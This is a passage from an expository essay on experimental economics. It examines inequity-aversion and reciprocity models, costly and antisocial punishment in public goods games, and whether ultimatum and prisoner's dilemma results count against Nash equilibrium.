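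The average β of 0.33 has the opposite problem, because it is below the 0.4 needed to match a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma, the 0.5 needed to give anything in the dictator game and the 0.6 needed to contribute to the public good. If everyone had the average parameters, they would all behave selfishly in all three games. The model can explain giving and cooperation only through people whose β is well above average, so how β varies between people matters more than its mean.

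### The dispute over the parameters

Because the model allows any mix of types, it can fit a wide range of behavior. Shaked (2006) argued in *On the Explanatory Value of Inequity Aversion Theory* that the model therefore explains very little unless researchers fix the mix in advance, and that Fehr and Schmidt had not done so properly.

The argument centred on a public goods experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, in which players could pay to reduce one another's earnings after seeing who had contributed. In the last round, about 80 per cent contributed everything. Fehr and Schmidt show that inequity aversion can produce this result if a group contains enough people who have both a high β, which makes them willing to contribute, and a high α, which makes them willing to pay to reduce free riders' earnings. They calculate that 61 per cent of groups drawn at random from their assumed population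 would meet this condition.

Shaked made several objections to this calculation:

- Ultimatum offers of one half show only that a proposer's β is above 0.5. Any value between 0.5 and 1 would fit, and Fehr and Schmidt chose 0.6, which is exactly the minimum that the experiment with punishment requires.
- The ultimatum data they used show how α and β are distributed separately, but not whether the same people have high values of both. Fehr and Schmidt assumed a perfect correlation only when they came to the experiment with punishment, which needs one.
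- Their proof for that experiment covers groups in which everyone else is entirely selfish. In their assumed population, 30 per cent of people are neither selfish nor willing to enforce cooperation.
- In the game without punishment, the prediction of nearly 100 per cent free riding is well above the observed 73 per cent.

Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used the model as a case study to argue that the field should tighten its standards. Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, replied that they had never claimed to estimate a unique distribution. They had said in 1999 that many distributions would fit and had called their comparison a "rather crude" first test. They added that their 1999 paper was mostly general propositions, and that the one about competing proposers holds for any mix of types.

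The two sides also disagreed about later experiments on employment contracts, for which Fehr and Schmidt assumed a simpler population in which 60 per cent of people were selfish and 40 per cent had an α of 2 and a β of 0.6. They explained that four types made the mathematics too laborious, and that they had used the same two types in all three of their papers on contracts. In one of these experiments, the model predicted average wages and effort almost exactly, but employers paid bonuses averaging 10.4, compared with the predicted 6.2.

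Shaked is right about the experiment with punishment. If its results influenced the choice of parameters, a rough match shows only that the model is compatible with them, which is much weaker evidence than a successful prediction. But this objection doesn't apply to the result for competing proposers, which holds for any parameters, and Binmore and Shaked accepted that the model predicts the market games no worse than selfishness does. In a rejoinder, they wrote that social preferences and social norms are real and "have been too long neglected". They preferred to explain behavior by norms that people bring into the laboratory. Fehr and Schmidt objected that such explanations can also fit any result, unless someone specifies beforehand which norm applies.

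### Does the same person behave consistently?

Most evidence for the model compares groups. If 40 per cent of people have a high β in one experiment and 40 per cent cooperate in another, the model seems to work, but these need not be the same 40 per cent. In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt themselves described a stricter test, which is to measure each person's parameters in one game and use them to predict what that person does in the next.

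Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, did this with 72 students at Royal Holloway, University of London. The students played four games once each and learned the results only at the end. The researchers could not calculate exact parameters from the answers of 11 students, which left 61.

The researchers calculated each student's α from the lowest offer the student would accept in an ultimatum game. To measure β, they gave the student a series of choices between taking £20 and leaving the other person nothing, or both receiving the same amount. That equal amount ranged from £0 to £20 each. A student who is indifferent between the two options when the equal division gives £*x* each has a β of 1 − *x*/20. The average student switched to the equal division at about £11 each, which corresponds to a β of 0.45.

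The other two games tested the formula's predictions. In a prisoner's dilemma played in turn, mutual cooperation paid each player £14, while defecting on a cooperator paid the defector £17 and the cooperator £7. The formula predicts that a second mover returns cooperation if 14 ≥ 17 − 10β, which means β is at least 0.3. The threshold for contributing in a two-person public goods game with a return of 0.7 is also 0.3. The students who returned cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma should therefore also have been the ones willing to contribute in the public goods game.

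The model predicted the behavior of the group as a whole well, but a person's α and β from the first two games did little to predict their choices in the others. Blanco and colleagues conclude that the model captures different motives in different games, and that these motives are only weakly correlated within a person. Noise may partly explain the weak correlations, since each student played each game only once. But it cannot easily explain why α also differs so much between games and individual choices in the meta-analysis, which averages over many people. Fehr and Schmidt accept that the model does less well with individuals and defend it as a simple tool for understanding average behavior.

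## Can reciprocity explain the results?

People seem to object more to getting less than the other player when that player has a decision to make, which suggests that they react to others' choices as well as to the final payoffs. Reciprocity means returning kindness for kindness and harm for harm, sometimes at a personal loss. A reciprocal responder rejects a low ultimatum offer because the proposer has been unkind, but might accept the same offer from a proposer who could not have made a better one.

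### The same offer with different alternatives

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, tested the reciprocity explanation with a small version of the ultimatum game. The proposer chooses between two ways to divide 10 units. One is always 8/2, which gives the proposer 8 and the responder 2. The other differs across four games, and in one of them it is also 8/2, so the proposer has no real choice. Responders decide whether they would accept 8/2 before they learn what the proposer picked. Anyone who cares only about the final amounts, whether selfish or inequity-averse, should respond to 8/2 the same way in all four games.

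Güney and Newell (2013), in *Fairness overrides reputation*, repeated the experiment with 50 psychology students in Sydney. They gave another 45 participants a version in which the proposer did not control which division the responder received. The table shows the percentage of responders who refused 8/2.

| The other possible division | Falk and colleagues | Güney and Newell, proposer in control | Güney and Newell, proposer not in control |
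|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 44 | 60 | 37 |
| 2/8 | 27 | 42 | 33 |
| None | 18 | 14 | 22 |
| 10/0 | 9 | 18 | 15 |

Responders refused an 8/2 split most often when the proposer could have offered an equal one. They refused it less often when the alternative was 2/8, perhaps because that split would have been just as unfair to the proposer. Few refused it when the alternative was for the proposer to keep everything, which made 8/2 the kinder choice.

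Between the first row and the last, refusals in Sydney fell by 42 percentage points when proposers chose the offer and by 22 when they did not. So perhaps half of the effect depends on what the proposer meant by the offer, though this is a rough estimate because there were so few participants. The other half is puzzling, because 8/2 pays the same in every row and nobody had chosen it. Responders may have compared the 2 units with what they could have received. They also answered for all four games, which could prompt comparisons that someone playing a single game would not make.

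Other experiments support a role for intentions. In 1995 Sally Blount found that people would accept less when a random device set the offer than when the proposer did. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher also ran a version in which a refusal reduced each player's payoff by 2 units instead of to zero. Refusing 8/2 then leaves the players with 6 and 0, which costs the responder money without narrowing the gap. An inequity-averse person would never do this, but 19 per cent of responders did, compared with 56 per cent in the ordinary version.

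People seem to care less about intentions when they reward others than when they punish them. In an experiment by Gary Charness, either an employer or a random device set workers' wages, and the workers then chose how much costly effort to make. They made more effort when wages were higher, even if the device had set them. At high wages, effort didn't depend on which had set the wage, but at low wages, workers made somewhat less effort if an employer had set it. Resentment of deliberately low wages therefore explains more of this behavior than gratitude for deliberately high ones.

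### Rabin's fairness equilibrium

Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, gave reciprocity its first general mathematical form. Rabin measures a player's kindness by comparing what the player gives the other with what the player could have given:

kindness = (other's payoff − equitable payoff) / (other's highest possible payoff − other's lowest possible payoff).

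The possible payoffs are those the player can bring about, given what the player expects the other to do. The equitable payoff is halfway between the highest and the lowest of them, leaving out wasteful results, in which one player could have had more at no cost to the other. A player's utility is then

own material payoff + other's kindness × (1 + own kindness).

Being kind raises a player's utility if the other player is kind and lowers it if the other is unkind, because unkindness counts as negative kindness. In a fairness equilibrium, each player maximizes this utility and all beliefs are correct, including each player's beliefs about what the other believes.

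In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5*X*, 3*X*, *X* and 0, *X* sets the stakes. If both players expect mutual cooperation, each can leave the other with 3*X* by cooperating or nothing by defecting, so the equitable payoff is the midpoint, 1.5*X*. Cooperating has a kindness of (3*X* − 1.5*X*)/3*X* = 0.5, and defecting has a kindness of −0.5. The partner's expected cooperation also has a kindness of 0.5. Cooperating is therefore worth 3*X* + 0.5 × 1.5, and defecting is worth 5*X* + 0.5 × 0.5.

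Now suppose both players expect mutual defection. A player facing a defector can give them 5*X* by cooperating or *X* by defecting, so the equitable payoff is 3*X*, and defecting has a kindness of (*X* − 3*X*)/4*X* = −0.5. The same calculation gives the second row of the table.

| What both players expect | Utility from cooperating | Utility from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation | 3*X* + 0.75 | 5*X* + 0.25 |
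| Mutual defection | −0.75 | *X* − 0.25 |

Mutual defection is a fairness equilibrium at any stakes, but mutual cooperation is one only if *X* is at most 0.25. When *X* is 0.1, a player facing a cooperator gets 1.05 from cooperating and 0.75 from defecting. When *X* is 1, the player gets 3.75 from cooperating and 5.25 from defecting. Kindness in this model cannot exceed one half, so material payoffs outweigh it once they are large enough. That prediction agrees with the Slovak and Indian ultimatum experiments. But Rabin does not say how much money one unit of payoff represents, so the model can't predict the amount at which cooperation should stop.

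In a reciprocity model, if the partner has no option but to cooperate, the partner's kindness is zero and the player defects at any stakes. Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts that someone with a β above 0.4 will cooperate whether the partner chose to cooperate or had to, because the payoffs are the same.

In this model, a player's best response can also depend on what they think the other player expects, even when the other player's action is the same. No change to the payoffs can reproduce this. Rabin gives the example of two people who want to spend an evening together, although one prefers opera and the other boxing. If the boxing fan goes to boxing expecting company, the opera fan's best response is to go too. If the boxing fan goes there expecting the other to be at the opera, the opera fan is being deliberately snubbed and may prefer to stay at the opera out of spite.

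The model wrongly predicts that dictators give nothing, since a recipient with no decision to make cannot have been kind. When the stakes are low, it usually allows both a friendly and a hostile equilibrium, without predicting which will occur. It also covers only games in which two players choose at the same time. If it is applied to a prisoner's dilemma played in turn, it allows an equilibrium in which the second player would cooperate even with a defector. Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger later extended it to more players and to games with several moves by tracking how beliefs change during play. Their version allows conditional cooperation, but it also has many equilibria, including one in which each player thinks the other is hostile and the proposer makes an offer that is certain to be refused.

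### Paying to punish

Some of the best-known evidence for reciprocity comes from public goods games with punishment, in which players can pay to reduce others' earnings. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published one such experiment in 2000, and it later featured in the dispute over Fehr and Schmidt's parameters. The option to punish raised average contributions from under 40 per cent of the endowment to about 85 per cent in groups that stayed together, and from about 19 to 58 per cent in groups that changed every round.

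Selfish players would not pay to punish anyone in the last round, because they would gain nothing from it. Free riders would know this and not fear punishment, and by backward induction the same is true of every earlier round. In a fixed group, though, a player who doubts that everyone reasons this way might punish a free rider in the hope of earning more later.

Fehr and Gächter removed this motive in a second experiment, published in 2002, in which none of the 240 students met the same person twice. Students could pay to punish one another, and each unit they spent took three from the target. Over six rounds, 84 per cent of them punished someone at least once. In about three-quarters of the punishments, an above-average contributor punished a below-average one. If a free rider contributed more after being punished, only later partners benefited, so Fehr and Gächter called this altruistic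 punishment. The term describes the effect and not necessarily the motive. When they asked students to imagine meeting a free rider, most said they would be angry.

Inequity aversion could also produce this behavior, because paying one unit to take three from a free rider narrows the gap in earnings. To test this, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher ran a version in which each unit spent took only one from its target, leaving the gap unchanged. Twenty-five per cent of participants still paid to punish free riders, compared with 36 per cent when each unit took three. Most of these punishers evidently wanted to hurt the free rider, whether or not it made earnings more equal.

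### Punishing people who contribute

Reciprocity can also work against cooperation. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the same public goods game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. Players could then assign each other member up to ten deduction points, and each point cost the punisher one token and the target three. A player who contributes nothing gains 12 tokens compared with contributing all 20, so four points cancel the gain.

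Students in every city punished free riders. In some cities they also punished people who had contributed at least as much as the punisher, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. It was most common in Muscat and Athens and rarest in Boston and Melbourne. The table gives average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in eight of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
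|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston when punishment was not allowed, but little more than half as much when it was. Across the 16 cities, people contributed less where there was more antisocial punishment (a rank correlation of −0.90). Someone who expects to be punished whatever they give has little reason to give more. In five cities, the option to punish made no significant difference to contributions.

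Revenge is a likely motive for antisocial punishment. In nine of the cities, students who received more punishment in one round gave out more antisocial punishment in the next. They did not know who had punished them, but they would naturally have suspected high contributors. If they were taking revenge, their antisocial punishment was itself a form of reciprocity, because they were returning harm for harm. Others may have wanted to earn more than the rest of their group.

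Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where the rule of law is weaker and where people more readily excuse tax evasion and fare dodging. These countries also differ in many other ways, and 16 groups of students are too few to separate the causes.

### When does punishment leave a group better off?

Punishment uses up money, so it can raise contributions and still leave a group poorer. In the game that Herrmann and colleagues used, each extra token in the fund raises the group's total earnings by 0.6 tokens, while each deduction point lowers them by 4. Each deduction point therefore has to bring in almost seven extra tokens to make up for this loss.

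Researchers had disagreed for two decades about how punishment usually affects welfare in public goods games. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues suspected that the answer depends on the game (*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026). They recruited 7,100 people online and varied 14 features, including the number of players (2 to 20), the number of rounds (1 to 30) and whether players could talk. This gave 360 experimental conditions, arranged in pairs that differed only in whether punishment was possible. They ran 320 conditions once each in an exploratory wave, then 40 new ones 8 to 12 times each in a second wave.

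Punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of the endowment in the first wave and from 74 to 82 per cent in the second. Alsobay and colleagues measured earnings on a scale on which 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes everything. But punishment lowered average earnings on this scale from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second, though the second difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

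The effects behind these averages varied widely. In the first wave, they ranged from a 43 per cent rise in earnings on this scale with punishment (from 0.56 to 0.80) to a 44 per cent fall (from 0.78 to 0.44). In the second wave, which is more reliable because of the repetition, they ranged from a 29 per cent rise to a 44 per cent fall. The true effects probably differ less than even this range suggests, because Alsobay and colleagues attribute only a little over a third of the variation between conditions to real differences, and the most extreme results are likely to be partly due to chance.

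They then trained a statistical model on the first wave and used it to predict the results of the second. To see which features mattered, they scrambled the model's information about one feature at a time and measured how much worse its predictions became.

- **Communication** mattered most. Scrambling it increased the model's error by 60 per cent, and punishment consistently worked better when players could talk. They may have used the chat to agree on what to contribute and whom to punish.
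- **The default** came second, at 18 per cent. In some games the tokens started in the common fund and players could withdraw them. This made punishment more effective when players could withdraw any amount, but less effective when they had to choose between all and nothing.
- **Length** increased the error by 11.5 per cent. More rounds made punishment more effective only if players could talk, and less so if they could see one another's earnings.
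- **Rewards** mattered less, at 4.6 per cent, but punishment consistently worked better when players could also pay to reward one another.

The amount of damage a punisher could do for a given price had almost no effect on the predictions, although experimenters have studied it closely. The finding on length is also unexpected, because Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton reported in 2008 that groups that played 50 rounds and could not talk earned more with punishment than without it. Perhaps 30 rounds is too short for the benefit to appear without communication.

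Alsobay and colleagues also asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to predict the second wave. None of the 553 did as well as the model, and the academics did no better than the public. So nobody could have predicted with much confidence, from earlier experiments, whether a particular group would gain from punishment.

### Punishment outside the laboratory

Abdullah Almaatouq, who helped lead the project, warned against applying its results directly to policy because of the "large gap between these stylized games and real-world settings" (MIT Sloan, *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research*, 2026). The philosopher Francesco Guala made a more general criticism in 2012. He accepts that people in experiments pay to punish free riders, and that this reveals something about their motives. Some researchers also use these experiments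 to explain how people sustain cooperation in everyday life, but he found little field evidence for that explanation.

In the small societies that anthropologists have described, people mostly respond to free riders with gossip, ridicule and avoidance, which put little burden on the punisher. When a community uses harsher penalties, its members usually agree on them first or leave them to someone with recognized authority, so no one bears the burden or risks revenge alone. Laboratory participants can usually only pay to reduce another player's earnings anonymously or do nothing.

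One could reply that costly punishment is rare in these societies because the threat of it is enough to sustain cooperation. But this makes the claim hard to test, since cooperation without visible punishment would then count as evidence for punishment. Communication was important in the experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, which fits Guala's account, because players who can talk can coordinate and express disapproval without paying to do so.

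### Why reciprocate with strangers?

Even selfish people may reciprocate in a long relationship, but it is harder to explain why anyone does so with a stranger they will not meet again.

Ernst Fehr, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and others think that many people are strong reciprocators, who willingly give up resources to reward cooperation and punish violations of norms even when they can expect nothing in return. They suggest that this disposition spread because groups with more strong reciprocators cooperated better and outcompeted other groups. On this view, people in one-shot games understand their situation and act on what they value.

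The rival explanation is that people carry over habits or instincts from ordinary life. Most people deal mainly with others who will meet them again or may talk about them. Someone who refuses to be cheated gains a useful reputation, and may go on refusing in a laboratory where no reputation is at stake. As Güney and Newell explain, some proponents think participants respond to subtle signs that others are watching. In one well-known experiment, people gave away more money when the computer screen displayed stylized eyes. But in 2017 Stefanie Northover and colleagues combined the studies of such images and found no overall effect on generosity.

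People do not simply mistake one-shot games for repeated ones either. Students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment contributed much more in fixed groups than in changing ones. Güney and Newell had another 96 participants play the small ultimatum game repeatedly, so that they could build a reputation. Averaged over four rounds, 49 per cent refused 8/2 when the proposer had no alternative, compared with 14 per cent in the one-shot game. When the alternative was an equal split, repetition did not increase refusals; 52 per cent refused, compared with 60 per cent in the one-shot game. Güney and Newell conclude that fairness matters more than reputation where an offer reveals intentions. However, repetition would also have failed to increase refusals of these offers if responders were already acting from a habit suited to repeated play.

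David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak proposed a different test in 2012. If cooperation is a habit, people should cooperate more when they have little time to think, since reflection would let them notice that the game is played only once. In a one-shot public goods game, people who had to decide within 10 seconds contributed more than people who had to wait at least that long.

In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated one of these experiments under a plan registered in advance. Among everyone randomly assigned to the two conditions, people under time pressure contributed 0.4 percentage points less than those who had to wait. In the original data, the same analysis shows that they contributed 8.6 points more. When the laboratories excluded everyone who had broken the time limits, as the original researchers had done, people under time pressure contributed 10.4 points more. But 66 per cent of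 the people under time pressure had missed the deadline, while only 7.5 per cent of those who had to wait had answered too early. Excluding them removes the slower deciders from the first group and hardly anyone from the second, so the groups are no longer comparable. If quick deciders are more generous to begin with, this alone would produce the 10-point difference.

Amanda Kvarven and colleagues combined 82 experiments that tried to make people rely on intuition, through time pressure or other methods such as having them memorize numbers while deciding. In 2020 they reported a small positive effect on cooperation, which came entirely from six experiments that told people to follow their emotions. Those instructions may have made participants think the experimenters wanted them to be generous. There is therefore little evidence that relying on intuition makes people cooperate more.

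This counts against the idea that reflection overrides a cooperative habit, but habits may also shape what people choose after thinking. In 2016, Alexander Peysakhovich and Rand tested the influence of habits more directly by trying to create them. Some participants first played repeated prisoner's dilemmas that were likely to last many rounds, so cooperating could earn them more, while others played ones that were likely to end almost at once. Everyone then played one-shot games. Those from the longer games gave more to strangers and were more willing to punish selfishness, although their earlier partners could no longer reward or penalize them.

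## Do the results count against Nash equilibrium itself?

In all three games, many people do something other than what selfish players would do in equilibrium. This alone does not show that people don't play Nash equilibria, because the selfish prediction combines several assumptions, any of which could be wrong.

### What each experiment tests

A player might depart from the prediction for selfish players because they care about something besides their own money, reason badly, or misjudge what others will do. As the table shows, every experiment tests the assumption of self-interest together with at least one other.

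| Choice | Reasoning required | Must the player predict others correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot prisoner's dilemma or public goods game | Noticing that one option always pays more | No |
| Ultimatum responder | Taking some money over none | No |
| Ultimatum proposer | Working out which offer earns the most | Yes |
| Repeated dilemma with a known end | Reasoning back from the last round | Yes |

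One-shot dilemmas hardly test Nash equilibrium, because a selfish player should defect whatever they expect others to do. Someone who cooperates may not be selfish, in which case equilibrium analysis may still work with the right utilities. Otherwise, they have failed to choose the option that pays them more, which is a more basic mistake than failing to reach an equilibrium.

Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, argued that most claims to have refuted equilibrium are premature for this reason. The players' preferences are part of the game, but experimenters usually just assume them. Weibull's example is a small ultimatum game in which the proposer either splits 100 equally or offers 10, and the responder can refuse only the offer of 10. The standard prediction is that the proposer offers 10 and the responder accepts. It requires five things to be true:

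- The responder prefers accepting 10 to refusing it.
- The responder acts on that preference.
- The proposer knows both of these facts, or thinks them likely enough.
- The proposer prefers getting 90 to getting 50.
- The proposer acts on this knowledge and preference.

If instead the responder would prefer that both players get nothing rather than accept an unequal split, and the proposer knows this, the equal split is the only subgame-perfect outcome. An equal offer is then evidence for subgame perfection, not against it. Each player can rank the game's three possible outcomes in six ways, not counting ties, so the same rules and money allow 36 different games.

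The criticism also applies to repeated dilemmas. The usual analysis assumes that players care only about their total earnings over all rounds, and not, for example, about getting even after a defection.

### Measuring preferences first

But a theory free to choose any preferences predicts very little, because if someone refuses an offer, we can always say that they preferred to refuse it. Samuelson (2004), in *Economic Theory and Experimental Economics*, similarly complains that fairness too often has an "I know it when I see it" quality. The social-preference formulas of the 1990s avoid this problem by keeping equilibrium and restricting utility to a definite form. Weibull proposes measuring preferences separately, before using them to predict play. This is difficult, because people who expect to play afterwards may misreport their preferences to influence their opponents.

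Healy (2024), in *Epistemic Experiments*, addressed this challenge with a prisoner's dilemma that paid each player $15, $10, $5 or $1. To measure the utility of each pair of payments to the two players, Healy asked participants what chance of getting a better result, with a worse one otherwise, they would consider equally good. Participants also stated how likely they thought their opponent was to cooperate. The table shows what 144 people chose.

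| Preference, according to the stated utilities | Cooperated | Defected |
|---|---|---|
| Defect whatever the other does | 18 | 79 |
| Do the same as the other | 18 | 11 |
| Do the opposite of the other | 1 | 3 |
| Cooperate whatever the other does | 8 | 6 |

Of the 45 people who cooperated, 24 made the best choice according to their own utilities and beliefs. Most of the other 21 had reported that they preferred to defect whatever the other person did. Healy suggests that they valued the act of cooperating itself. That would not be irrational by Weibull's standards, since a player may care about how an outcome came about, but Healy measured only how people valued the payments. Some of the 21 probably made a mistake, because another 13 people defected when cooperating was their best choice, and valuing cooperation cannot explain that.

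Even players who act on their preferences may fail to reach an equilibrium if they don't know what their opponents want. Brunner, Kauffeldt and Rau (2017), in *Does mutual knowledge of preferences lead to more equilibrium play?*, had 164 people in Heidelberg rank eight pairs of payments and then play four small games. About half of them could see how their opponent had ranked the payments. In 147 decisions, the player had a unique equilibrium strategy that was not dominant, so the best choice depended on what the opponent would do. In those decisions, people chose the equilibrium strategy about 29 per cent of the time when they couldn't see their opponent's ranking and 51 per cent when they could.

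Some of the apparent failure of equilibrium comes from players not knowing which game they are in. But with only two options, 51 per cent is no better than choosing at random. People still chose an option about a quarter of the time when, by their own ranking, it was worse whatever the opponent did. Knowing everyone's preferences would therefore not be enough to make the equilibrium prediction accurate.

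### Selfish players who are unsure of one another

Even selfish players may cooperate in a repeated dilemma with a known end if each thinks the other might be unselfish. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues developed this idea in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982).

Take ten rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat with probability *q* and otherwise always defects. A selfish player could defect throughout, or could play grim trigger for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. Against tit-for-tat, defecting throughout earns 14 and waiting until the last round earns 32. Against constant defection, the two plans earn 10 and 9. Waiting is therefore better if

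18*q* > 1 − *q*,

which means that *q* is above 1 in 19.

This calculation leaves out reputation. A selfish partner also has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat, because defecting early would reveal their selfishness and end the cooperation. Cooperation then becomes safer for both players, until the last rounds approach and a good reputation is worth less than the gain from defecting. Each player is still selfish and plays an equilibrium strategy. The only change is that selfishness is no longer common knowledge. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation also becomes possible after a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds.

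The evidence that reputation explains cooperation is mixed. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993) varied whether people could build reputations and how likely they were to think their opponent altruistic, and its results strongly supported the reputation theory. Healy considers the theory refuted by two later experiments, one by Kagel and McGee and one by Cox and colleagues. In any case, reputation cannot explain cooperation in one-shot games or in a known last round. The resilient cooperators in Mao and colleagues' experiment kept cooperating through the tenth round, so they were more like the unselfish partners that selfish players hope to meet than like selfish players building a reputation.

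Healy uses the centipede game to propose a simpler explanation for some early cooperation. Two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing sum. Backward induction predicts that a selfish first player takes immediately. In one version, passing cost little and helped the other player a lot, and at about 44 per cent of the decision points, players preferred to pass whatever the other did. Selfish players often passed too, because they correctly expected that the other might pass back. In another version, whoever took got $15 or more and left the other $1, and few people wanted to pass for the other player's sake. With most players selfish, backward induction predicted behavior well, and 68 per cent of the final games ended at the first decision.

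### Selfish players who make mistakes

In the experiments that Goeree and Louis (2018) review in *M Equilibrium*, people made mistakes less often when those mistakes would lower their payoffs more. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) built a theory on this kind of error in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. In a quantal response equilibrium, players are more likely to choose options with higher expected utility but do not always choose the best one, and each player takes the others' errors into account.

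In the usual version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(λ × its expected payoff), where λ measures how sensitive players are to payoffs. When λ is zero, they choose at random, and as λ grows, their choices approach a Nash equilibrium.

Let each player in the example dilemma cooperate with probability *p*. Cooperating earns 3*p* on average, and defecting earns 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. Defecting is therefore better by 1 + *p*, and the equilibrium condition is

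*p* = 1/(1 + exp(λ(1 + *p*))).

The cooperation rate appears on both sides of the equation because the gain from defecting depends on how often the other player cooperates. At λ = 0.5, putting 0.34 into the right-hand side gives 0.34, so selfish players cooperate 34 per cent of the time.

| λ | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 34% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.6% |

Error of this kind can produce a lot of cooperation, though never a rate above 50 per cent. But more than half of people cooperated in six of the eight games that Gächter and colleagues gave to online workers, who each played only once. In one game, 64 per cent cooperated. The theory also predicts that people will cooperate less when they can gain more by exploiting a cooperator, but average cooperation in these games stayed at about 55 per cent as that gain rose from 100 to 300 points.

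The same limit applies to the public goods game, where selfish players who err in this way contribute less than half of their tokens on average. Students in the 1984 experiment by Isaac, Walker and Thomas contributed 57 to 59 per cent of theirs when the return was 0.75. Such errors also cannot explain the Kenyan farmers' behavior in the ultimatum game, because they refused low offers far more than half the time.

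These limits depend on what one assumes about the errors. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that if errors can follow a different pattern for each option, the theory can fit any frequencies of choice in any finite game, even if the errors average zero. Suppose that players overestimate the payoff from cooperating by 2 points nine times out of ten and underestimate it by 18 points the rest of the time, so that the errors average zero. If 90 per cent of players cooperate, defecting is better by 1.9 points, so an overestimate of 2 is just enough to make someone cooperate. The theory would then fit 90 per cent cooperation among selfish players.

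A good fit to a single game is therefore weak evidence unless researchers restrict the errors in advance. Goeree and Louis reply that one mild restriction, that people choose better options more often than worse ones, is enough to make the theory testable. In the prisoner's dilemma, that restriction again limits the cooperation rate to one half. Capraro (2013), in *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, objects more broadly that quantal response, level-k and inequity-aversion models all have free parameters and so describe behavior without predicting it. That objection is too strong, since researchers can estimate the parameters in one game and test them in another, but many papers report only how well the model fits.

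### Limited reasoning and learning

Level-k models drop the assumption that players predict one another correctly. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player the best reply to level 1, and so on. Suppose everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0. But if random choices average 50, a level-1 player picks 33 and a level-2 player picks 22. Weibull reports that some participants worked out the equilibrium and still picked a higher number, because they rightly expected others not to pick 0. So people may depart from equilibrium even when they can find it. *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?* finds that limited ability cannot account for how at least 60 per cent of participants reasoned about each other's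 rationality. Level-k reasoning might help explain when people start defecting in a repeated dilemma, but it cannot explain why anyone cooperates in a one-shot dilemma, because every selfish player above level 0 defects.

In learning models, players may reach equilibrium through experience. Alvin Roth and Ido Erev, and separately John Gale, Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson, applied such models to the ultimatum game. Refusing 10 out of 100 costs a responder only 10, so responders learn slowly to accept low offers. A proposer whose offer of 10 is refused loses 50 compared with an accepted equal split, so proposers learn quickly to offer more. Low offers then become rare, so responders have even fewer chances to learn. Even a little noise can keep play far from the subgame-perfect equilibrium for a very long time. This is a plausible account of proposers, but Samuelson asks what responders could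 have to learn in such a simple game. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, make the same objection, arguing that responders already know that refusing costs them money and do it anyway to get even.

### Where the selfish prediction does well

In the 1991 market experiment by Roth and colleagues, competing proposers soon gave the responder almost everything. Equilibrium predicts this whether players are selfish or averse to inequity, so the result is poor evidence that they are selfish. It is still good evidence for equilibrium, because the prediction holds for many different preferences and the experimenters did not have to know which ones the players had.

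People also accept very unequal results in the best-shot game, where only the largest contribution to a public good counts. In equilibrium, one player pays for everything and the other pays nothing. Samuelson describes an experiment by Vesna Prasnikar and Roth in which players settled on such outcomes. One could explain this by saying that people tolerate inequality when the alternatives are worse for everybody, but Samuelson warns that each such exception makes fairness less useful in a theory.

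Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton defended the standard theory by arguing that the ultimatum game is an unusually harsh test, because it gives the proposer nearly all the bargaining power. They added a second stage in which the responder can make a counteroffer, but over a smaller sum. If 100 shrinks to 25, for example, a selfish responder can expect almost 25 by refusing, so the proposer should offer about 25 at the start. Their results came much closer to the subgame-perfect equilibrium than those from the ultimatum game.

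Later bargaining experiments gave mixed support. Departures from equilibrium were often smaller than in the ultimatum game, but Jack Ochs and Roth found that changing the length of the game and how fast the money shrank did not affect behavior as the theory predicts. Researchers also have no agreed standard for how close behavior must be to equilibrium to count as consistent with it. One measure is how much money people lose by not choosing their best reply. Samuelson notes that these losses are small in many experiments where behavior looks far from equilibrium, but relatively large in the ultimatum game. Binmore's defence therefore works better for bargaining in general than for responders who reject offers in the ultimatum game.

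### Why sequential games may be more telling

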